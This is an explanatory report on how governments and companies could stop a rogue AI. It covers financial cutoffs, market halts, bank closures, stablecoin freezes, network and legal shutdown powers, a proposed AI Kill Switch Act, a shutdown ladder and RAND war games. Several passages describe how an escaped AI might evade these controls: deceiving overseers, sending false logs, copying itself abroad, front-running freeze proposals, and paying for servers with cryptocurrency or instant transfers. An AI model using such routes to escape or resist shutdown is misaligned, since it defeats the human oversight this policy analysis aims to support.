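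Cutting off banks has changed governments' behavior slowly or not at all. Iran signed the nuclear deal three years and four months after its banks lost SWIFT, and other sanctions and a change of president contributed. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine in December 2026. A threat might achieve more than a cutoff, since a government that has little to gain from the AI could give in before its banks lost access. The threat would be most credible against a small country that depends on imports and pays for them through a few banks. Even in that case, the officials imposing the cutoff would have to keep some payments open, because the government might need to buy foreign equipment and expertise to remove the AI. The government would also have to let outsiders check that it had removed the AI.

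Cutting banks off from SWIFT is least effective against the countries that have most of the advanced chips. The EU is very unlikely to disconnect American banks, because about half of all payments through SWIFT are in dollars. Disconnecting China's large banks would interrupt Europe's trade from the first day and give China a strong reason to move the messages that CIPS still sends over SWIFT onto its own network.

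## Closing markets, banks and payment systems

Cutting banks off from SWIFT leaves a country's own markets and most of its domestic payments running. Exchanges and governments can halt these too, and have done so for periods ranging from five seconds to several weeks.

### Automatic trading halts

The narrowest closures are circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move past a set limit. American exchanges adopted their first in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in one day. The current version is based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. If the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent limit applies.

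The 7 percent limit halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, once just a second after the market opened. The exchanges described the process to the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). A computer compares the index with the limits every second and alerts the exchanges when the index falls to one of them. More than 9,000 shares and about 900,000 options stopped trading this way. The Chicago futures exchange CME did not receive these automatic alerts. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later, by which time some 4,400 more contracts had been traded. A manual step would probably take much longer in a shutdown that nobody had rehearsed, because CME's staff were already on the phone and knew what to do.

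The exchanges concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The World Federation of Exchanges also judged them effective in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Both studies come from the industry that runs the halts, and neither could show what would have happened without them. The halts gave investors time to think but did not change their views of the pandemic, and the index fell further after all four, to between 8 and 12 percent below the previous close.

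A much shorter pause helped during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. S&P 500 futures fell 12.75 points, or about 1 percent, in roughly half a second, according to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange. Its software then paused trading for five seconds. The price rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes, the company's chairman told the US Senate (Duffy, 2010). CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing buyers back by giving traders time to enter new orders and cancel old ones.

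The pause did not stop the program that regulators blamed for setting off the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager was using the program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, and that it kept selling until 2:51 p.m., more than five minutes after the pause. CME disputes that the program set off the crash, because it accounted for less than 9 percent of trading while it ran. The pause also did not help individual shares, which were losing buyers as the futures recovered. Some sold for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, the Associated Press reported. The market-wide circuit breaker never tripped because the Dow fell only about 9 percent and the first threshold was then 10 percent.

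China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days in January 2016. A 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day, the 15-minute halt began at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed for the day at 1:33, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* Investors had only about six minutes to trade between the end of the halt and the close. On 7 January the market closed about half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night, saying its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", as quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

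Investors who expect a market to close have a reason to sell before it does, which can push prices toward the limit. This "magnet effect" was probably stronger in China because the second limit was only two percentage points beyond the first. In the United States the gap is six points, and the index never reached the second limit in March 2020. The Chinese slump also had other causes. Share prices in Hong Kong, where the breaker did not apply, also fell 7 percent that week, according to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016).

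Both countries' rules show why the details of a halt matter. American exchanges have since fixed some of the weaknesses in their rules. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes separate limits for futures at night, when the share market is closed. A move of more than 3.5 percent within an hour pauses trading for two minutes. According to the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange also proposed rules in 2022 requiring it to join every industry-wide test of the halts and to help analyze each halt that occurs.

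### Software that nobody stopped in time

Circuit breakers react to prices, so they can fail to stop a program that is doing enormous damage to its owner. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, started using new software to send orders to exchanges. A technician had installed it on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated old code that no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders.

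In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) puts the loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing $3.15 billion of others. The trades pushed some prices up and others down, so they would have had little effect on a broad index, even though 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10 percent.

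Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody treated such emails as alarms. When trading began, senior staff saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the software sending the orders. Engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading, and at one point removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then developed the same fault.

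Knight could have ended the problem at any moment by disconnecting its order system from the exchanges. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to do this. A rule requiring brokers to have automatic limits had been in force for about a year, and Knight had concluded that it complied. The delay resembles the one at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the staff on call responded to an alert by advising that the run could continue. In both cases, staff had a working way to stop the system but were still trying to understand the problem.

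### Closing an exchange for days

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US stock exchanges stayed closed until 17 September, their longest closure since 1933. They stayed closed mostly because the attacks had destroyed telephone and data lines in lower Manhattan and rescue workers needed the streets. Banks kept paying each other, and the Federal Reserve lent them about $45 billion on 12 September to cover payments that had not arrived. When the exchanges reopened, the Dow fell 7 percent on the first day and 14 percent over the week. The closure may have made the fall more orderly.

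Russia closed its share market for longer, from 28 February to 24 March 2022. The main index had fallen by a third on 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Trading resumed in 33 stocks for about four hours a day, but Russia barred foreigners from selling and banned short selling (betting on falling prices). The index rose 4 percent on the day trading resumed, but this is weak evidence of recovery because many of the likely sellers could not sell.

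While the Moscow exchange was closed, certificates representing shares in large Russian companies kept trading in London. Sberbank's certificates fell to about one cent before the London Stock Exchange suspended them in early March. A full halt in American shares would also need the cooperation of several countries, because the shares now trade in many places, including platforms that stay open overnight.

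Exchanges also fail by accident. On the night of 27 November 2025, the cooling system broke down at a data center near Chicago that CME uses, and trading in CME's futures stopped for more than ten hours. CME did not move to its backup site because it at first expected a quick repair. Some brokers stopped offering the affected products, and others quoted prices of their own. The damage was limited, partly because it was Thanksgiving night and many Americans were not trading. People who held futures couldn't sell them on the exchange but could still make or lose money on them.

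### Closing the banks

Governments have mostly closed banks to stop depositors from withdrawing all their money at once. The three best-known cases differ in how much they left running:

| Closure | Length | Cash withdrawals | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, March 1933 | 7 to 9 days for the soundest banks | Almost none | Wages, food and medicine |
| Cyprus, March 2013 | 12 days | Cash machines only, with limits as low as €100 a day | Card payments in shops |
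| Greece, June and July 2015 | 3 weeks | €60 a day | Domestic card payments and transfers, and foreign visitors' cards |

President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank on 6 March 1933, after most states had already restricted withdrawals. While the banks were closed, people made do with IOUs and locally printed substitutes for money. Inspectors let the banks they judged sound reopen from 13 March. By the end of the month, people had returned about two thirds of the cash they had been hoarding, according to the economist William Silber. Share prices rose 15 percent on the day the New York Stock Exchange reopened. The closure worked because people believed that the reopened banks were safe. After a shutdown against an AI, they would have to believe that the AI no longer had access to the banks' computers, which is harder to check.

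In Cyprus, banks reopened with a withdrawal limit of €300 a day and restrictions on sending money abroad, the last of which ended in April 2015. The economy shrank by about 6 percent in 2013. But the rescue also took nearly half of uninsured savings at the country's largest bank, so the closure caused only part of the contraction. The London branches of Cypriot banks stayed open during the closure, and press reports at the time described money leaving through them.

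Greece is the better guide to what people can endure. The European Commission expected output to fall by 2 to 4 percent in 2015, but it fell by less than 1 percent. A survey of Greek manufacturers in July gave the worst result on record because many could not pay foreign suppliers. But Greeks had withdrawn tens of billions of euros in the months before the closure and could still pay each other electronically, and tourists could use their own cards at cash machines. This suggests that a modern economy can survive a few weeks without bank branches if domestic electronic payments keep working. A shutdown that also stopped those payments would probably do far more damage.

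A limit on cash would hardly affect an AI, which could use banknotes only if a person spent them for it. Greece's restriction on paying foreign companies would have mattered more. It stopped Greek cards from working for many foreign online services, including Apple's iCloud storage, and Apple responded by giving its Greek customers a free month. A hosting company could also offer free service to customers in a country whose banks had closed, and it might unknowingly do so for a rogue AI.

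Greece ended its limits on domestic cash withdrawals in October 2018 and its last controls, mainly on transfers abroad, in September 2019, more than four years after it closed its banks. Officials can shut banks over a weekend, as they did in Cyprus and Greece, but removing the controls can take years if people might still rush to withdraw their money.

### When settlement stops

Governments can also close the system that moves money between banks while leaving the banks open. The evidence on the effects comes from accidents. On 24 February 2021, all 14 of the Federal Reserve's payment services, including Fedwire, failed after someone accidentally triggered automated maintenance during business hours (Banking Dive, 2021). Fedwire was down from about 12:40 to 3:15 p.m. (Associated Press, 2021). It normally handles more than $3 trillion a day, according to DCD's *Federal Reserve interbank payment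 system suffers outage*, but the outage was short enough for banks to send most of the delayed payments later that day.

The European Central Bank (ECB) had a longer outage on 27 February 2025 in T2, which settles large payments in euros, and T2S, which settles trades in shares and bonds. Faulty hardware slowed both systems from 8:07 a.m., and they stopped soon after 10, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails*, a statement from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. The ECB first suspected its database, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025), and found the hardware fault later. The connections to T2S reopened at 6:20 p.m., and the ECB moved the main deadline for settling trades from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m., according to The TRADE's *European trade settlement outage resolved after incident reverberates through market on Thursday*.

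During an outage in the ECB's payment system, banks were told to keep queuing payments, and an emergency channel stayed open for the most critical ones, according to Metrobank Wealth Insights' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system*. Daily Sabah reports that some wages, pensions and welfare payments still arrived late. People who live from one payment to the next would suffer first if such an outage lasted several days.

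A backup system does not guarantee a quick recovery. In October 2020, T2's predecessor, Target2, failed for about 11 hours, which Central Banking's *Eurozone’s RTGS system suffers major outage* calls its longest unexpected outage. The backup did not start, so operators had to move the whole system to another region, according to Finextra's *Target2 experiences total system failure, Sepa payments delayed*. The ECB's payment system had two short outages on 29 June and 6 July 2026, both caused by the same software update (The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026)).

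Banks have backup plans for such failures, and these would let some payments continue during a deliberate shutdown. *Best Practices for Mitigating Systemic Risk*, from the Payments Risk Committee, a group of banks sponsored by the New York Fed, recommends that banks send urgent payments through CHIPS, a private American network, if Fedwire fails. Banks that don't belong to CHIPS should arrange to use one that does. In longer outages, the Federal Reserve can process critical payments by hand. A government that wanted to stop large dollar payments would therefore have to close CHIPS as well and tell banks not to follow their emergency plans.

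The euro area has another large gap because its banks can also settle through TIPS, a separate ECB system for instant payments that runs day and night. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, banks kept an average of €88.8 billion in TIPS overnight in December 2025, while customers' payments came to about €4.8 billion a day. Payments between banks in TIPS do not reduce the total held there, so if officials closed T2 but left TIPS open, instant payments could continue until some banks ran short, which might take weeks. Half of these payments are for €100 or less, but €100 is enough to rent a server with two H100 processors for about half a day.

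Card payments have a similar delay, because a customer's bank approves the payment at once but the money moves later, at settlement. If settlement stopped, a hosting company could still see an approved payment and start the server. It would hesitate only once it doubted that the money would ever come. Stopping settlement for a few hours would therefore mostly inconvenience banks and people waiting for their wages, and do little to stop an AI from buying computing power.

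### Cash and cryptocurrency

Cash would keep working in any of these closures for as long as people had some. An AI could use it only through human helpers, which would make its payments slow and easier to trace. Cryptocurrency is the more serious gap, because programs can send it without human help, even when banks and exchanges are closed.

Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer who could stop a payment. Thousands of computers around the world keep the records, and a transfer goes through if enough of them accept it. A government could close the exchanges on its territory where people trade these coins for ordinary money, but an AI could still pay a hosting company that accepts the coins directly.

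Stablecoins are tokens that a company promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. They are more practical than bitcoin for paying bills because their value barely moves, but they depend on the banks that hold the company's reserves. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, it held $3.3 billion belonging to Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC. People kept trading USDC over the weekend while banks were closed, and its price fell below 88 cents. The price recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. A long closure of American banks might therefore make stablecoins much less useful even if transfers continued, though an AI that expected this could hold bitcoin instead.

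### How stablecoin issuers freeze tokens

Stablecoin issuers can also block particular users, which nobody can do with bitcoin. The program that tracks a stablecoin contains a blacklist of addresses, which work like account numbers. Once Circle adds an address to the list, that address can no longer send or receive USDC. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, can stop a blacklisted address from sending tokens, and can also destroy those tokens and issue new ones to the victim of a theft. The decision to blacklist an address can take hours or days, after which the block takes effect within seconds.

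Tether's own safeguards have also let some owners move money before it was frozen. On the two main blockchains that carry USDT, one employee proposes a freeze and others have to confirm it. The proposal is public, so the owner of the address can see it before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million between proposal and confirmation since 2017. In one case the gap was 44 minutes. People need luck or special software to notice a proposal in time, but an AI could watch for one constantly and move its tokens within seconds.

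The share that issuers manage to freeze depends mainly on what the thief took. In July 2023, someone withdrew more than $125 million from Multichain, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Circle and Tether froze about $65 million, roughly half, within days. The North Korean hackers who stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 took almost entirely ether and related tokens. Issuers and other companies froze about $43 million, or 3 percent, in the first days. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that just under 4 percent was frozen and that investigators had lost track of about 28 percent. Investigators could still trace most of the rest on public blockchains but couldn't stop it from moving.

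Some targets of a freeze have switched to other tokens. In March 2025, Tether froze about $28 million held by Garantex, a Russian exchange under sanctions, and Garantex suspended its services. Blockchain analysts later found that customers' balances had moved to a new exchange through A7A5, the ruble-backed token whose issuer is beyond the reach of Western governments.

Issuers can also pause every transfer of a token on a blockchain, using a function built into the programs behind both USDC and USDT. This is one of the few parts of the financial system where one company could stop payments worldwide within minutes. A pause would cut the AI off only from what it held in that token, but would lock the savings of millions of people, many of them in countries such as Argentina and Nigeria, who hold stablecoins because they don't trust their own currency.

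### Stopping an AI's trades and payments

Trading halts are best suited to an AI whose trading is the danger. If it sold so fast that prices collapsed, a circuit breaker would pause trading within seconds, without anyone having to identify the seller. The AI's broker would then have to disconnect it before trading resumed. In the 2010 flash crash, the pause lasted only five seconds, and the automated program that had been selling continued to sell afterwards.

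A trading halt would do little to stop an AI that traded to raise money. A thousand rented servers would cost a few million dollars a month, and an AI could earn that without moving an index by 7 percent, because American investors trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of shares a day. A broker is more likely to notice, because it can see each customer's orders, and the automatic limits that Knight lacked would work just as well on an AI's trades. But the broker may not know that its customer is an AI, and a careful AI could stay within the limits.

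Freezing an account disrupts far fewer payments than closing a payment system. T2 settled an average of 431,067 payments worth €1.93 trillion a day in 2025. If officials closed it to stop one payment, they would delay all the others. Freezing the paying account would avoid this, but the bank would first have to know that the AI was using it.

The bank would also need to act fast. Since October 2025, every bank in the euro area has had to let customers send instant payments, which take at most ten seconds, at any hour. The general limit of €100,000 per payment no longer applies. An AI with access to accounts at six banks could move money through all of them in about a minute, before an investigator could act on the first alert. It could get new cryptocurrency addresses even more easily than bank accounts, because they are free and require no identification.

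As a middle course between freezing a known account and closing entirely, banks could block or delay new payments to hosting companies without knowing which customer was the AI. They could identify these companies by the code that card networks assign each seller for its type of business. American banks have long used these codes to refuse payments for online gambling. The restrictions would hurt every business trying to rent more servers, but would not affect shops, wages or pensions. Some payments would get through because sellers can have the wrong code or accept cryptocurrency.

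## Who could order a shutdown, and how fast

A bank can block a customer's payments and a company can disconnect its own servers without asking anyone. A government that wants every carrier or bank in the country to do the same needs a law that lets it give the order. American law gives the president fairly clear power over banks and radio but much weaker power over cables, and nobody has tested these powers against software acting on its own.

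### American powers over networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 sets a lower threshold for closing radio stations than for closing wire facilities, which include cables. If the president proclaims a national emergency, he may close any radio station or have a government department take it over. This power probably covers mobile masts and satellite terminals, since they transmit by radio. To close wire facilities, he must proclaim a state or threat of war. Congress added the wire provision in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor.

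Most internet traffic travels through cables, so the legal case for a shutdown would depend on whether a rogue AI can count as a threat of war. Government lawyers could argue that an AI attacking the power grid is such a threat, and their argument would be stronger while a foreign state remained a suspect. Proof that the AI had acted alone could weaken the legal basis for a shutdown at the same time as officials became more certain that they needed one.

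In 2010, senators proposed emergency powers over critical networks, which critics called a kill switch. After Egypt cut off its own internet access in 2011, the sponsors rewrote the bill to say that neither the president nor any other official could shut down the internet, even under section 706 of the Communications Act. The bill never passed, so the 1942 wording of section 706 still applies.

Mobile service is the only network for which the US government has a standing shutdown procedure. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials cut service in the tunnels into Manhattan, fearing that someone might set off a bomb by phone. The next year a federal telecommunications office drew up the procedure, called Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). A state's homeland security adviser or the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can request a shutdown. A federal coordination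 center checks who is asking, asks them a series of questions about whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers. Restoring service follows a similar process.

The government has never published SOP 303 in full. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked for it in 2012, after San Francisco's transit agency cut mobile service in several stations to disrupt a protest. A federal judge ordered its release in 2013, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The government argued that someone who knew the questions in the procedure could impersonate an official and turn service back on. An AI that can imitate voices makes that argument stronger. The case was only about secrecy, and no court has ruled on whether a shutdown under SOP 303 would be lawful.

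California's state and local agencies need a judge's order to interrupt communications, but in an extreme emergency they may act first and apply for the order within six hours.

The president also has emergency economic powers, mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most American sanctions. The act lets him block property and transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. An AI that escaped from a company in California might not meet that condition, at least until it had copied itself to other countries. The act exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and judges relied partly on its exemptions when they stopped the government from banning TikTok in 2020.

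These sanctions are also limited to property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction some of the programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, because nobody could own or change them. A rogue AI's wallet might raise the same problem. The Treasury could more easily sanction a foreign hosting company that kept serving the AI.

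### Powers over banks and exchanges

Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a First World War law on trading with the enemy, though his lawyers were unsure that it applied. Three days later, Congress approved the closure and passed a provision, still in force, that limits banks in the Federal Reserve System to the business the Treasury secretary permits during an emergency declared by the president. The provision covers the largest American banks and doesn't require a war or a foreign enemy, so it would suit an AI emergency much better than section 706. It also allows exceptions, as in 1933. It doesn't cover cryptocurrency or banks outside the Federal Reserve System, and the states would have to close those banks.

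The SEC can suspend trading in a single stock for up to ten business days. It can also halt all share trading for up to 90 days if the president tells it he does not disapprove. The futures regulator has separate emergency powers over exchanges such as CME. Officials could therefore easily close American markets lawfully, but that would be one of the least useful responses to a rogue AI.

### Britain, the European Union and the treaty rules

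British ministers have wider powers over cables than the American president. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, the responsible minister can have the regulator, Ofcom, suspend or restrict a provider's service to protect public safety or national security. The minister does not need a war or a vote in Parliament. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows broader emergency regulations, which lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case. The Treasury can also suspend banking business by order under a 1971 law.

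The European Union has no power to close the internet. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and its open internet rules forbid providers to block traffic except for a few reasons, including to comply with national law or protect the network. Each government would therefore have to act under its own law, and some would face quick challenges in court. France blocked TikTok in its Pacific territory of New Caledonia for two weeks during riots in May 2024. Its highest administrative court later held that a government may block a service in exceptional circumstances, but that this block was unlawful because it had no time limit and officials had not first tried milder measures.

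EU member states can also close their own banks, as Greece and Cyprus did. Removing banks from SWIFT takes an EU decision, and the shortest gap between that decision and the cutoff has been two days. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market, but this would not affect copies that had already escaped.

International law hardly restricts a country that wants to disconnect itself. Article 34 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lets states cut off private communications that appear dangerous to their security. Article 35 lets them suspend all international service, including traffic in transit, if they immediately notify the other members. Human rights treaties require restrictions on communication to be necessary and proportionate. The ITU constitution doesn't oblige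 any country to suspend service at another's request, so it doesn't help against an AI running in a country that refuses to act.

### The ladder in the Brown University report

The report by Colgan and colleagues at Brown University, published in October 2026, is mostly about electricity, but it places cutting the power at the end of a ladder of six steps. The later steps are generally more forceful and involve people further from the AI:

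| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
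| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its systems |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Officials miss one connection, or lack a suitable law |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

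The order of steps 4 and 5 makes sense because one operator can switch off a whole building, while cutting its network access requires action by every company that connects it. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers for step 5 ill-suited, untested or both, which fits the wording of section 706. They are discussing a single facility, and cutting off a whole country would involve the same problem at thousands of buildings.

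Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It extracts payments that look like consulting fees and sends the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent. They point out that a capable AI would try to cause all the failures on the ladder, for example by deceiving the people who could order a shutdown, so the failures are not independent accidents.

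Officials who know which building the agent is running in may want to cut its power, but electricity law has no procedure for this. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (Heatmap News, 2026) explains that the rules do not foresee an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away. The best-known federal emergency power over electricity, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is designed to keep power flowing during shortages. A court could order a disconnection, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Even after a disconnection, backup generators might keep the data center running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and stayed on.

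Courts can be faster than this suggests if someone has already prepared the case. In February 2010, after Microsoft had spent months investigating a network of hijacked computers called Waledac, a federal judge secretly ordered the disconnection of 277 internet domains that controlled it, before its operators knew that Microsoft had sued. Courts can also help with neutralization. In April 2021 one let the FBI delete hackers' software from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners.

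Colgan and colleagues exclude threats to civilization, in which officials might disregard the law. Their finding is therefore most relevant to a moderately dangerous AI, where a utility's lawyers would still insist on seeing a valid order. They also assume that the AI can't quickly move elsewhere. If it can, they think a shutdown is unlikely to work.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), deals with the third step of the ladder. A draft dated ten days before the bill's introduction covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial services. DHS would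 update these definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. These incidents include an AI sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage also counts.

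Once DHS determined an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and could appeal in court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records. Investigators would need these to find other copies of the model, but the preserved weights would need guarding.

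The ordinary penalty is up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn an average of $1.4 million a day from the model, so defying an order would soon ruin it. The largest developers could afford to defy one for longer.

The bill does not give DHS power over networks. DHS can issue an order only to "the covered entity at issue", and the text never mentions carriers, exchanges or banks. The bill's list of possible actions is not exhaustive, so DHS might try to order a company that runs both a large model and a cloud network to disconnect part of that network. It could not give the same order to the company's competitors, or use the bill against a small firm or hobbyist whose computer was running a stolen copy of the model.

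An incident does not count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the exemption might cover the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that it was exempt. DHS could reply that the test stopped being structured when the agents reached another company's servers, but the bill doesn't settle the point.

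*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who sponsors the "kill switch" bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. DW describes the "switch" as a set of technical processes that the company would disable or slow down, rather than a physical device. The best evidence for the bill may be how long OpenAI took to find every running version of its models in July. A company that had to prove it could stop a model would have a reason to track where every copy was running.

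The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is an opinion piece against the bill. One real danger is that an intruder could use a shutdown mechanism to turn off models that hospitals or utilities depend on. The bill directs DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and its suggested measures include moving users to a backup system or an older model.

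The government may already have some informal power over cooperative developers. A law firm's article published by NEPIC, a British industry group, says the US government made Anthropic turn off two new models in mid-2026 because it feared people could use them as weapons. If that is right, the bill would mainly matter for a company that refused.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but Democrats will then control the House and he will be their fourth-ranking member there.

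### Britain's refusal

British legislators proposed a broader power that summer in amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, would let a minister turn off AI systems or whole data centers if they posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly. Eleven MPs supported him. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment in the House of Lords, and the campaign group ControlAI backed both efforts, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems used in*.

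The UK government rejected the "kill switch" proposal in September, arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC as saying the rejection made the proposal unlikely to become law, though it could still go through Parliament. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought switching off access to a model would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

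This is a good argument against relying on a British switch, but it doesn't fully answer Sobel. If copies of a rogue AI were running in a data center near London, shutting down the data center would stop those copies whatever happened abroad. Britain would also want other countries to have the power to shut down their own data centers, and it could hardly ask for that after refusing the same power at home. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the related concern that British firms rely too much on foreign technology.

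The government has since moved somewhat toward its critics. On 23 September its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such powers could help officials notice an escape sooner. In December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it (PoliticsHome, *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines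 Being Drawn On AI?*, 2026).

### Four rehearsals at RAND

The RAND exercise by Smith and colleagues shows how people might use such powers. RAND ran the same two-hour scenario with four groups, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. RAND lists 17 of the 50 players as current or former government officials and the rest as analysts. They played the heads of departments advising the president.

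In the first half, a cyberattack had hijacked vehicles, drones and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players in all four groups tried to identify the attacker, because the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks.

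The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was attacking, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down infected machines, but did not know which ones to choose or whether the government could do it. The players said that if they couldn't rule out further attacks, they would favor more aggressive and disruptive action.

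The second half of the game was set a week later, after intelligence had confirmed that AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world. All four groups now wanted to attack the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a private channel to China, but nobody had set one up. One group realized that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate any response.

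The week's delay was scripted, so it does not show how long attribution takes. Real cases have often taken longer. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Sony Pictures hack 25 days after it came to light in November 2014, and Western governments took about eight months to blame Russia for the NotPetya attack of June 2017. Officials may privately know who is responsible much sooner, but they would also need to convince carriers, courts and allies.

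### From detection to effect

No government has gone through every step of a shutdown against a rogue AI, but each step has a rough precedent:

| Step | Precedent | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | OpenAI, from the start of the Hugging Face intrusion to linking it to its own alert, July 2026 | 9 days |
| Identify the attacker | FBI, Sony Pictures, 2014 | 25 days |
| Obtain legal authority | Roosevelt, from taking office to closing the banks, 1933 | 1.5 days |
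| Decide | US aviation authorities, from the first crash to ordering all aircraft to land, 11 September 2001 | Just under 1 hour |
| Carry out the order | Iran, January 2026 | 2.25 hours |

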